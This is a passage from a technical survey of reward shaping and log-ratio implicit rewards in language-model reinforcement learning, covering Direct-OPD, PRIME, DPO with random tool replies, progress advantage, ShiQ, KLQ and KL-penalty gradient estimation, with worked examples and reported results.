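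They also compared two denominators for the log-ratio. If the denominator is the model currently in training, the reward shrinks to zero as that model approaches the copy, as in ordinary distillation. If it is the original model, the reward doesn't shrink this way, and training was more likely to surpass the copy. With a fixed denominator and no KL penalty, nothing in the reward keeps the model from moving past the copy, so the outcome depends on the clipping and the number of steps.

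### Carrying a change to a different model

Suppose the new run also starts from a different reference policy, π₂. The same substitution gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π₂(y|x) · (π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β').

This is the new model, reweighted by the change that training made to the old one. If π₁ is soft-optimal for R, then π_new is the optimal policy for training π₂ on R with coefficient β'.

That equality requires summing the log-ratios over later tokens. In the two-token example, suppose β' = β and the new model differs from the old reference only in writing a second A after a first A 20% of the time instead of 50%. Training it on either R or the summed log-ratios gives a first A a probability of 0.74. A rule that counts only the current token's log-ratio gives 0.80, because it still gives a first A its old credit even though the new model is less likely to follow it with a second A, the better continuation.

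*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to avoid compute-heavy reinforcement learning on large models. Its method, Direct-OPD, trains a stronger student using the log-ratio between a small model's versions before and after reinforcement learning as a token reward, and penalizes the student for departing from its starting point. The table gives results with R1-Distill-1.5B as the small model and JustRL-1.5B as its trained version.

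| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

Two of the students were already better than the trained small model. Ordinary distillation from that model lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to about 50%, because it trains the student to match the weaker teacher. Direct-OPD took about 4 hours on 8 A100 processors. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's change gave better accuracy than training the larger model directly for the same number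 of steps.

The formula describes these experiments only loosely. Feng and colleagues credit each token with its own log-ratio, consider only the student's most likely tokens, and ignore later tokens. They also can't know the scale of the reward, because the small model's β can't be recovered from its probabilities. They therefore adjust the new KL coefficient during training, raising it by 1% when the average token reward is positive and lowering it by 1% when negative. Since the coefficient depends on the step rewards, the invariance proofs no longer apply.

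A higher log-ratio reward didn't reliably mean better accuracy. Training Qwen3-1.7B with a 6,000-token response limit moved it further toward the small model's change than a 2,000-token limit did, but average accuracy was lower (45.6% versus 48.8%). The researchers suggest that the small models' log-ratios become unreliable late in a long response, where the text looks less like their own.

When the teacher was larger than the student, Yang and colleagues also tried using the teacher's starting model, instead of the student's, as the reference in the log-ratio. This improved their extrapolated results. Their optimum still differs from Direct-OPD's because it extrapolates from the teacher, not the student.

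### Implicit rewards alongside the outcome

The methods so far take the log-ratio from finished models. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trains the reward model and the policy together. Both start as copies of one fine-tuned model, which also serves as π_ref. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a program checks the answers. The trainer drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
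2. The reward model π_φ gives each token the reward β log(π_φ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), with β = 0.05.
3. The trainer updates π_φ so that the sigmoid of a response's total log-ratio predicts whether the answer is correct. This needs no labels for individual steps.
4. The trainer updates the policy with the sum of two returns, one from the outcome and one from the token rewards that remain from the current token onward.

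The reward model's probabilities must sum to 1, which limits how well it can fit the outcomes. Suppose π_ref solves a problem with probability p, and every correct response has the same total c. Then π_φ solves it with probability p · exp(c/β), which can't exceed 1, so c is at most β log(1/p). For p = 0.5, this limit is 0.035, which the sigmoid converts to a 51% predicted chance of being correct. Totals for wrong responses have no lower limit, so the model has to fit the outcomes mostly by lowering those totals.

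If wrong responses total −0.965 in this example, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 1, the same as for the outcome reward. Adding the two rewards doubles the gap. If the policy had a KL penalty, this would halve the effective KL coefficient, by the β/(1 + α) rule with α = 1. But Cui, Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0 in all their experiments. The β of 0.05 only scales the reward and doesn't keep the policy near π_ref.

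Without a penalty, only the highest-reward responses matter, and these stay the same if all correct responses to a prompt have equal log-ratio totals and all wrong ones have lower totals. Otherwise, the combined reward favors some correct responses over others, and a large enough error in the totals could give a wrong response the highest reward.

The baseline also introduces a preference about length. The trainer subtracts the average token reward of the other responses from every token's reward, so the total subtracted grows with length. If that average is −0.001, subtracting it over 500 extra tokens adds 0.5 to a response's total, half the reward for a correct answer.

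The reward also changes at every iteration. At the start, π_φ equals π_ref and all token rewards are zero. Later, the token rewards depend on the responses the policy has written so far. Any claim about the optimal policy therefore holds only for the reward model at one iteration, and the proof for changing potentials doesn't apply because the total rewards change too. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also changes the reference, using the previous policy in the denominator. Its proof that the step rewards, one per agent action, fit the Bradley–Terry model likewise covers one reference at a time.

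Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that averaged 28.8% on seven math and coding benchmarks before reinforcement learning. The table shows the averages after 240 steps.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps as training with the outcome reward alone, and its average was 43.9% after 592 steps. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, because solving one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 raises the average by about half a point.

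One ablation happens to test a form of shaping that preserves the optimum. It subtracted the sum of the log-ratios up to the current token from the outcome reward, as a baseline. This gives the same return as potential-based shaping with that sum as the potential and a potential of zero at the end. The average was 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for plain REINFORCE and 37.8% when the log-ratios served as extra rewards. Most of the gain thus appeared only with the version that changes the objective. Separating the benefit of earlier feedback from that of a different total reward would require a run that gives the same total reward, all at the last token.

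When the researchers froze the reward model during training, its accuracy at telling correct from incorrect responses fell as the policy changed, while the accuracy of updated reward models rose. Starting the reward model from the fine-tuned model worked better than starting it from a reward model trained on 500,000 additional responses. The researchers suspect that the extra responses, which came from other models, differed too much from the policy's own.

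Using the current policy as the reference instead of the original model made little difference to the training reward. Recomputing the token rewards after each update of the reward model also made little difference, although it improved the reward model's accuracy.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, found that the reference model could be omitted when using the reward model to choose the best of several finished answers. Omitting it in training would change the objective, because this adds β log π_ref(y|x) to each response's total reward and so favors text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

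## Allowing for tools and other sources of chance

So far, each token has led to exactly one next state. This no longer holds when a model works as an agent, because after it calls a tool, opens a web page or answers a user, something outside the model writes the next piece of text. Potential-based shaping still preserves the soft optimum, and a log-ratio still measures how good a token was. But the log-ratios no longer add up to the reward of the trajectory (the full sequence of the model's turns and the replies to them).

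*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all turns and replies so far. The text still only grows, so each state has one history. The KL penalty covers only the tokens the model writes.

A reply counts as random if the text so far doesn't determine it. A program's output usually isn't random, because the same code gives the same result. A user's answer often is random, for example when two users send the same request but have different budgets in mind.

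### Shaping with random replies

The substitution proof already averages over next states, so it needs no change, and Gleave and Toyer state their theorem for any transition probabilities. The telescoping proof also still holds. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the added rewards sum to −Φ(x) along every trajectory, whatever the replies are.

The next state s' has to include the tool's reply. If a trainer adds the potential of the text just before the reply and later subtracts the potential of the text just after it, the difference between the two stays in the total reward. This changes the optimal policy unless such differences average out to zero.

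When tool replies or other events are random, the constant-sum test is stricter than necessary. Step rewards with the same sum on every trajectory still leave the optimal policy unchanged. So does a bonus that averages to zero over the possible replies, because rewards with the same expectation over next states have the same soft optimum. The exact condition is that the sum has the same average under every policy. A developer who finds that the sums vary therefore has to resample the replies before concluding that the step rewards change the optimal policy.

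Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, build token rewards that pass even the stricter test. After an agent finishes a task, a copy of the model rescores its tokens with a description of the relevant skill in the prompt. The trainer subtracts the average score within each turn, so each turn's rewards sum to zero. They caution that this is only an algebraic identity and that policy invariance would need a fixed potential. Zero totals would actually be enough if the trainer used only each trajectory's total, but the method also uses each token's own score to adjust the size of that token's update, which can change the policy that training produces.

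### What the log-ratios add up to

With random replies, the soft Bellman equations give

β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')] − V(s).

The deterministic version had V(s') in place of its average. Summing over a trajectory with total reward R now gives

sum of log-ratio rewards = R − V(x) − Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')]).

Each term in the last sum is luck, meaning how much better the actual reply was than the average reply to the same turn. Luck averages to zero over many trajectories, but it can be large in any one. Xiong and colleagues show that with probability at least 0.9, total luck is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. If ten replies each change the soft value with a standard deviation of 0.1, that limit is about 1.3, which is more than the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

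Even without chance, a log-ratio didn't show which token the reward was paid on. With chance, the total is lost as well.

The log-ratio reward is still in the same equivalence class as the original reward, because the two differ only by shaping and by amounts that average to zero over replies. Training on either leads to the same soft optimum, even with a new β, as long as the reply probabilities don't change.

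### Choosing actions or reweighting trajectories

Suppose a model chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of +2 or −2 with equal probability. Let β = 1 and the reference policy be uniform.

One objective, J, is the expected reward minus the KL penalty on the policy. Both actions have an expected reward of 0, so the soft-optimal policy chooses the gamble with probability 0.50.

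Another approach starts from the trajectories that the reference policy would produce, multiplies the probability of each by exp(R/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1:

| Trajectory | Reference probability | exp(R) | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 1 | 0.210 |
| Gamble, wins | 0.25 | 7.39 | 0.776 |
| Gamble, loses | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The gamble now has probability 0.79 and wins 98% of the time. No policy can produce this distribution, because a real gamble wins only half the time. If a policy gambles with probability 0.79, its average reward is still 0 and its KL penalty is 0.18, so its J is lower than the untrained reference's.

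The two approaches agree when the policy is the only source of chance, which is why the formula for π\* could weight whole responses by exp(R/β). In general, reweighting maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty over all distributions of trajectories, including those that change the probabilities of the replies. If the replies must keep their real probabilities, those probabilities cancel in the KL divergence, and only the penalty on the policy remains.

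The reweighted version arises naturally when researchers treat control as a problem of inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, asks which actions are likely, given that the trajectory was "optimal", an event whose probability grows with exp(R). With random transitions, this replaces the average E[V(s')] with

β log E[exp(V(s')/β)],

which is 1.32 for the gamble instead of 0. The best possible reply dominates this expression, so the resulting policy seeks risk. Levine fixes the problem by letting the inference change only the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the fix with a lottery: knowing that you won shouldn't change your estimate of the odds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction.

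The error grows as β shrinks. Gleave and Toyer point out that under the reweighted model an agent can in effect choose a lucky outcome, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of its improbability. At β = 0.1, the penalty for an outcome with a probability of 1% is only 0.1 · ln 100 ≈ 0.46. A gamble that yields 2 with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses 100 is then worth about 1.54, and under the model the agent is nearly 5 million times as likely to choose it as the safe action.

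They also warn against rewarding the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the replies. In the original example, rewarding the coin flip's entropy would add ln 2 to the gamble's value and raise the probability of choosing it to 0.67, although its expected reward is no higher.

Reinforcement learning with real replies and a penalty on the model's own tokens optimizes J. Imitating selected trajectories can produce a different policy. Suppose a developer samples trajectories from the reference policy, keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(R), and trains the model to copy the actions in the ones kept. The model learns to gamble 79% of the time, because the selection discards most of the losing gambles.

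The same problem affects the earlier formula that calculates exact log-ratios by averaging exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations. For the gamble, it gives 0.46 instead of the correct 0.

### Fitting DPO to trajectories with random replies

The DPO loss compares the summed log-ratios of two trajectories. V(x) cancels, but the effect of luck doesn't, because it differs between trajectories. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the loss is "biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy" when people compare total rewards and replies are random.

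The difficulty comes from chance in the replies. When replies are predictable, the intermediate soft values cancel however many turns there are. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead attributes the difficulty to multiple turns, on the grounds that the normalizing constant depends on the state and so can't cancel.

The dataset in the table compares the safe action with several gambles. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the actual payoffs, with β = 1 and a uniform reference as before. Comparing a won gamble with a lost one has no effect on DPO training, because both contain the same action and their log-ratios cancel.

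| Gamble | Average payoff | Soft optimum under J | Reweighted trajectories | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2, equally likely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| +6 (25%) or −2 (75%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| +2 (75%) or −6 (25%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| +2 (75%) or −100 (25%) | −23.5 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.85 | 0.66 |

DPO gets the first gamble right only because that gamble's payoffs are symmetric. When payoffs are asymmetric, it favors gambles that usually win, even if a loss is disastrous. This happens because once people almost always prefer the safe action to a loss, making the loss larger hardly changes their choices.

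The result changes if people judge the decision rather than its outcome. Under the soft regret model, they compare sums of Q − V, which equal the log-ratios even with random replies. They would then be indifferent between the safe action and each of the first three gambles, and DPO would correctly learn a probability of 0.50.

Xiong and colleagues suggest correcting for luck by training a separate network to estimate the soft values, then adding the estimated luck to the DPO comparison as a margin, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments used a code interpreter. The model's code determines the interpreter's output, so the ordinary loss was valid. They left the interpreter's text out of the log-ratios. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 77.5% before this training and 83.9% after it. On MATH, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, to 51.2%.

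For conversations, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) avoids the problem by averaging values over the next state and applying a KL penalty at each of the model's turns, as J does.

### Progress Advantage

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use log-ratios to score the steps of language-model agents. Their score, called progress advantage, compares each token's probability under a model after reinforcement learning with its probability under a reference model. Computing it requires no further training.

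They derive the equation for random replies and conclude that the log-ratios don't recover the reward. But they show that each log-ratio still equals the token's soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), because Q averages over what might happen next.

The researchers describe the advantage as a comparison with the average action, which isn't quite right because V also includes the KL penalty. As a result, the log-ratios of the trained policy's own tokens average above zero, and summing them can favor long trajectories. The researchers therefore also consider averages.

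The proof assumes the trained model is exactly soft-optimal for the task reward. If it isn't, the log-ratios are still exact advantages, but for a different reward, because Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers random transitions.

Oh and colleagues extend their claim to training without a KL penalty by arguing that clipping has a similar effect. They show that if every token's probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the reference, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. But a policy can be close to the reference without being soft-optimal, which requires probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/β). Standard clipping also compares the policy with the one that generated the latest batch, so the policy can move far from the original reference over many updates.

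In the first set of experiments, a model attempted each task eight times and a scoring method picked one attempt. The table shows average success over four benchmarks that cover function calls, online shopping, office and banking tasks, and airline customer service.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best competing scoring method | 33.6% | 55.8% |
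| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A successful attempt whenever one existed | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Most of the gain came from shopping and airline service. On the office and banking tasks, both models did better with a single attempt that always chose the most likely token.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried 25 rules for combining token scores and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed rule for all settings, progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but the researchers chose that rule using the same results. Many of the rules take the highest or lowest token score in a step, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those scores to predict success.

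Another experiment tested whether the score could distinguish successful from failed customer-service conversations. A random success outscored a random failure 78% of the time on airline tasks, averaged over four models, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. The judge did better on retail tasks, with 82% against 69%. There were only 50 airline tasks, and the researchers don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

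These conversations hardly test the theory for random replies, because the simulated user was another language model set to choose its most likely words, and most of the variation between attempts therefore came from the agent. The reference models were usually base models without any instruction training, so the log-ratios also include changes from earlier training stages.

A smaller experiment addressed both problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games themselves, so they knew the true reference. Every move in Sokoban has a predictable result, while the intended move in FrozenLake succeeds only 80% of the time. For each of 64 starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts and selected one by its average log-ratio.

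With the true reference, the score picked a successful attempt for every Sokoban position. With the base model as the reference, it improved on random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, all the references gave similar gains, with results far below perfect selection, which the researchers attribute to the random moves.

The equation for luck supports that explanation. Two attempts can contain equally good decisions and differ only in whether the agent slipped. Exact log-ratios would give both attempts the same score, just as they do for a won and a lost gamble. This helps in judging decisions, but it limits how well the score can identify successful attempts.

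## Choosing among rewards with the same optimum

In several of the experiments above, rewards with the same soft optimum produced different models. This is consistent with the invariance theorems, which apply only to the exact maximizer, while training takes a finite number of noisy steps.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that maximizing J over a model's parameters is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). The best policy a network can represent therefore doesn't depend on which reward in the class the trainer uses, so the network's limited capacity alone doesn't explain the differences. But many algorithms also have to estimate values, which differ between rewards in the class.

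### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards and starts from Q₀. The other receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀ + Φ. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates, because their errors are equal:

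r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The same holds with a soft value in place of the maximum.

Most learners choose actions by the differences between Q-values within a state, and Φ(s) doesn't affect those differences, so the two learners also behave alike. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict because they require both learners to receive the same samples. This objection is too strong for a table of Q-values, because the two learners draw their actions from the same distribution at every step and neither gets better experience on average. With a neural network, the equivalence still holds if the second learner adds Φ to the network's output as a fixed term, which doesn't change the gradients. Pretraining the network to match Φ would give it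 different weights and different updates.

A potential can therefore slow learning in the same way as bad starting values. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. Even a potential equal to the optimal values may not help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which gives every optimal action a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative value. If all estimates start at zero, untried actions look as good as the best one, so the learner keeps trying them. If they start slightly below zero, the first optimal action the learner finds immediately looks better than the untried ones.

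Learning the potential during training can also change the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examined a method that turns advice into a potential Φ(s, a) while the agent trains. Behboudian and colleagues proved that starting this potential at zero does not guarantee the same optimal policy, contrary to what the method's designers had claimed. The shaped values are offset by the current potential, not the initial one, and this offset can differ between actions. Their correction restored the optimal policy, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

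### ShiQ

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) use shaping in *ShiQ* to give a language model better starting values. They aim to apply Q-learning to the model's own logits, so that the model can learn from stored responses without a separate value network.

The log-partition function v(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s, a) turns the logits ℓ into probabilities, since log π(a|s) = ℓ(s, a) − v(s). The simplest approach would be to train the logits to equal Q. But the soft-optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/β), so generating text would then require the reference model as well. Theorem 2 avoids this by defining g = Q/β + log π_ref. The soft Bellman equation becomes

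βg(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + βv_g(s'),

where v_g is the log-partition function of g and the last term disappears after the final token. The softmax of g is π*, so the trained model can generate text alone.

Training would naturally start from the reference model's logits. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is optimal, so training should change nothing. But substituting those logits into the equation leaves an error of β(v_ref(s') − v_ref(s)). This error is generally nonzero because the logits in each state have an arbitrary offset, which makes v_ref vary between states.

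Suppose in the two-token example that both first tokens have a logit of 3 and all second tokens have a logit of 1. With zero reward and β = 1, the equation gives a target of 1 for each first-token logit. If A is sampled and an update moves its logit a tenth of the way to this target, the logit falls to 2.8. The probability of choosing A first drops from 0.50 to 0.45, although no reward favored either token. An equal update for B would restore the probability to 0.50, but in a network these updates also change the logits in other states.

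Theorem 3 removes the error by shaping the reward with Φ = −βv_ref:

β(ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)) = r(s, a) + β(v_ℓ(s') − v_ref(s')).

If r is zero and ℓ = ℓ_ref, both sides are zero. The softmax of ℓ is still π*, by the same substitution as before. Clavier and colleagues set the discount to zero after the last token, which enforces the terminal condition. At the optimum, the left side is Q and β(v_ℓ − v_ref) is the soft value V. In the example, the logit of a first A rises from 3 to 3 + ln 4 while that of a first B stays at 3, which gives A a probability of 0.8.

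This equation links each token only to the next, so a reward at the end reaches earlier tokens slowly. In a table, the first update changes only the last token's logit, the second update also reaches the token before it, and a 500-token response needs 500 updates. Theorem 4 adds up the equation from any position t to the end. For an outcome reward, the loss at that position is the square of

R(x, y) − β log(π_ℓ(y_≥t)/π_ref(y_≥t)) − β(v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)),

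where y_≥t is the rest of the response and both of its probabilities are conditional on s_t. At the optimum, this expression is zero along every response, whichever policy wrote it. The method can therefore use old data without correcting for how likely the current model is to write it. But the proof that minimizing the loss gives π* assumes that the dataset covers every response the reference model can produce, which no real dataset does.

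Clavier and colleagues first tested the loss on a choice among three actions with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, using data in which 70 to 90% of the samples were the worst action. ShiQ converged to the soft optimum, as did the version without shaping and CoPG, which compares the total rewards of two responses. ShiQ was slightly faster.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the agent received either a single reward of 7 at the goal, or 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal. All the methods succeeded with the single reward, but only ShiQ consistently collected both parts of the divided reward. The two schemes don't share an optimum, because an agent that reaches the goal without visiting the intermediate square gets 7 under the first and 3 under the second. CoPG's failure is still informative, because the total rewards it compared included the 4 it missed.

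The researchers then trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B. On data about helpfulness and harmlessness, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG, although CoPG trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which ShiQ does not require. When ShiQ received a reward for each turn, it outperformed both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on a benchmark of function calls over several turns. That benchmark had only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing.

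The ablations on the helpfulness and harmlessness data compare losses that all have π* as their optimum in theory:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full ShiQ | About the same reward as CoPG |
| Only one equation per response | About the same as full ShiQ |
| No shaping by v_ref | Higher initial loss, lower reward |
| Only next-token equations | Reward did not propagate well |

Shaping therefore helped here without changing the optimum.

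### KL-regularized Q-learning

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, solve the same starting problem without shaping. Their method, KLQ, writes the action value as

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

and trains both parts together. The policy starts as the reference model, and V comes from a new output layer with random weights. Because V is separate, the offsets in the reference logits don't matter. Adding a potential to the reward would leave the log-ratio's target alone and change the target for the new layer from V to V − Φ. A potential close to V would then leave that layer little to learn.

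KLQ learns from fresh samples and uses λ-returns, which blend estimates that use rewards from different numbers of future tokens. At λ = 1, the estimate is the full return. Lower values of λ rely more on V, which reduces noise but introduces bias while V is inaccurate. Brown and colleagues prove that fitting Q exactly at each iteration gives the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO. This version penalizes distance from the previous policy with weight β(1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of the estimated error that each target corrects. They used α = 1, which makes this penalty zero.

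With Pythia-1B, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards on summarization and dialogue, with a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts. Brown and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### When shaping is only a baseline

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by an estimate of how well things went after that token. Suppose the estimate is the full return G_t, the sum of all rewards from token t onward. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, shaping changes it to

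G_t − Φ(s_t).

The model has not yet chosen token t in state s_t, so Φ(s_t) is a baseline. It leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates more or less noisy. The table shows the updates to the logit of a second A after a first A, when the two-token policy still equals the uniform reference:

| Φ(A) | Return for A | Return for B | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
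| 0 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1.24 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −5 | 6.79 | 5.69 | 0.27 | 3.12 |

The best potential here is 1.24, the current policy's own value after a first A. A bad potential makes the update five times noisier than it is without shaping. The first token's update is the same in every row because the added potential and its later subtraction cancel in that token's return.

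Some trainers give every token the total reward of its response, minus the average total of other responses to the same prompt. Potential-based shaping lowers each of these totals by the same amount, Φ(x), so subtracting the average cancels it. Adding shaping to such a trainer therefore leaves every update unchanged, apart from rounding.

Truncated estimates behave differently. Many PPO trainers add up rewards for only n tokens and let a value network, or critic, estimate the rest:

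r_t + … + r_{t+n−1} + V_c(s_{t+n}) − V_c(s_t).

Shaping adds Φ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t) to this sum. If the critic has fully learned the shaped rewards, its values are lower by Φ, and the two changes cancel. If it learned the original rewards and never adapts, Φ(s_{t+n}) remains. That term depends on the tokens the model chose, so it isn't a baseline.

For instance, suppose n = 1, Φ(A) = 1 and the critic is fixed at the original soft values. Choosing A as the first token earns an extra credit of 1, which doesn't include the subtraction on the next token. Training converges to a policy that chooses A first with probability 0.92 instead of 0.80, the same result as if the potential were never subtracted. The error disappears if the critic learns the soft values for the shaped reward, or if the trainer uses full returns.

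*Advantage Matching* notes that a learned critic biases truncated estimates even without shaping, because the critic lags behind the policy. The paper avoids critics by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. But in Brown and colleagues' first tests of λ, relying partly on a critic seemed to help KLQ. A good potential leaves a critic less to learn, so shaping could reduce the bias as well as cause it.

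Clipping also makes the choice of baseline matter. PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it falls below 1 − ε times its old value. Suppose ε = 0.2 and earlier updates on the same batch have cut B's probability to 0.7 times its old value. Without shaping, the return for B is positive (the table's first row), so PPO still pushes B's probability up when it processes a sampled B. With Φ(A) = 1, the return is negative (second row), so clipping blocks any further update from that sample. Normalizing token advantages across a batch can also change the updates, because Φ affects the spread of the advantages.

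### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

Shah and colleagues' comparison showed that developers may put the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss, and that some versions do not follow J's gradient. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) identify what those versions optimize instead.

A change in the policy affects the average log-ratio in two ways, by changing the log-ratios and by changing which responses the model samples. Automatic differentiation of a loss on sampled responses captures only the first effect, which averages to zero for the plain log-ratio. For the lower-variance estimate popular with GRPO, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1, it gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies reversed. If we treat a complete response as one action, the optimum is then

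π_rev(y|x) = βπ_ref(y|x)/(λ − R(x, y)),

where λ is a number, unrelated to the λ of λ-returns, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the two-token example, the formulas give:

| Penalty | β | Probability of AA | Log-ratio reward of AA minus that of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 1 | 0.600 | 1.79 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 1 | 0.608 | 1.68 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.1 | 0.99998 | 1.79 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.42 |

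With the reversed penalty, the log-ratios understate the true reward gap of ln 6 ≈ 1.79, severely when β is small. So they are not the reward used to train the model, even if training reached its optimum exactly. Potential-based shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged under the reversed penalty, by the telescoping proof.

Half the squared log-ratio has the right gradient for a single action, but when applied token by token it leaves out the penalties on later tokens, as do the token updates used in distillation. In the example with β = 1, training would converge to choosing A first with probability 0.82 instead of 0.80, because the KL penalty of 0.13 after that choice is left out. Tang and Munos fix this by including the later log-ratios, which is the same as putting the penalty in the reward and using full returns.

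The errors mattered little when the policy stayed close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, the reversed penalty gave much the same trade-off between reward and KL as a correct gradient. They then minimized the initially large divergence between an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The reversed gradient made little progress, token-by-token gradients did better, and gradients that included later tokens worked best.

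### Training with β = 0

Much reasoning training drops the KL penalty. Without it, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. One such policy might use a single method for every problem, while another uses several. Shaping leaves this set of optimal policies unchanged but doesn't determine which one training reaches.

Any positive β removes the ambiguity. All correct responses have the same reward, so the soft optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. As β approaches zero, the probability of wrong answers goes to zero, leaving the reference policy restricted to correct responses and rescaled, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) derives. Little reward is lost when β is small. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the soft value of the prompt is at least 1 − β log(1/p), or 0.98 for p = 1% and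 β = 0.004. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss for general rewards, but its bound grows with the response length and with the logarithm of the rarest token's inverse probability. For a 1,000-token response whose rarest possible token has a probability of one in a million, the bound is 55 at this β.

Letting β approach 0 gives a different result from setting β = 0. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training without a KL penalty collapses onto the correct strategies that were most likely at the start, because exact gradient steps raise the logit of each correct strategy in proportion to its current probability. The table follows such training for a model that starts with 8% probability on correct method 1, 2% on correct method 2, and 90% on a single wrong answer.

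| Success rate | Method 1's share of correct answers, β = 0 |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99% |

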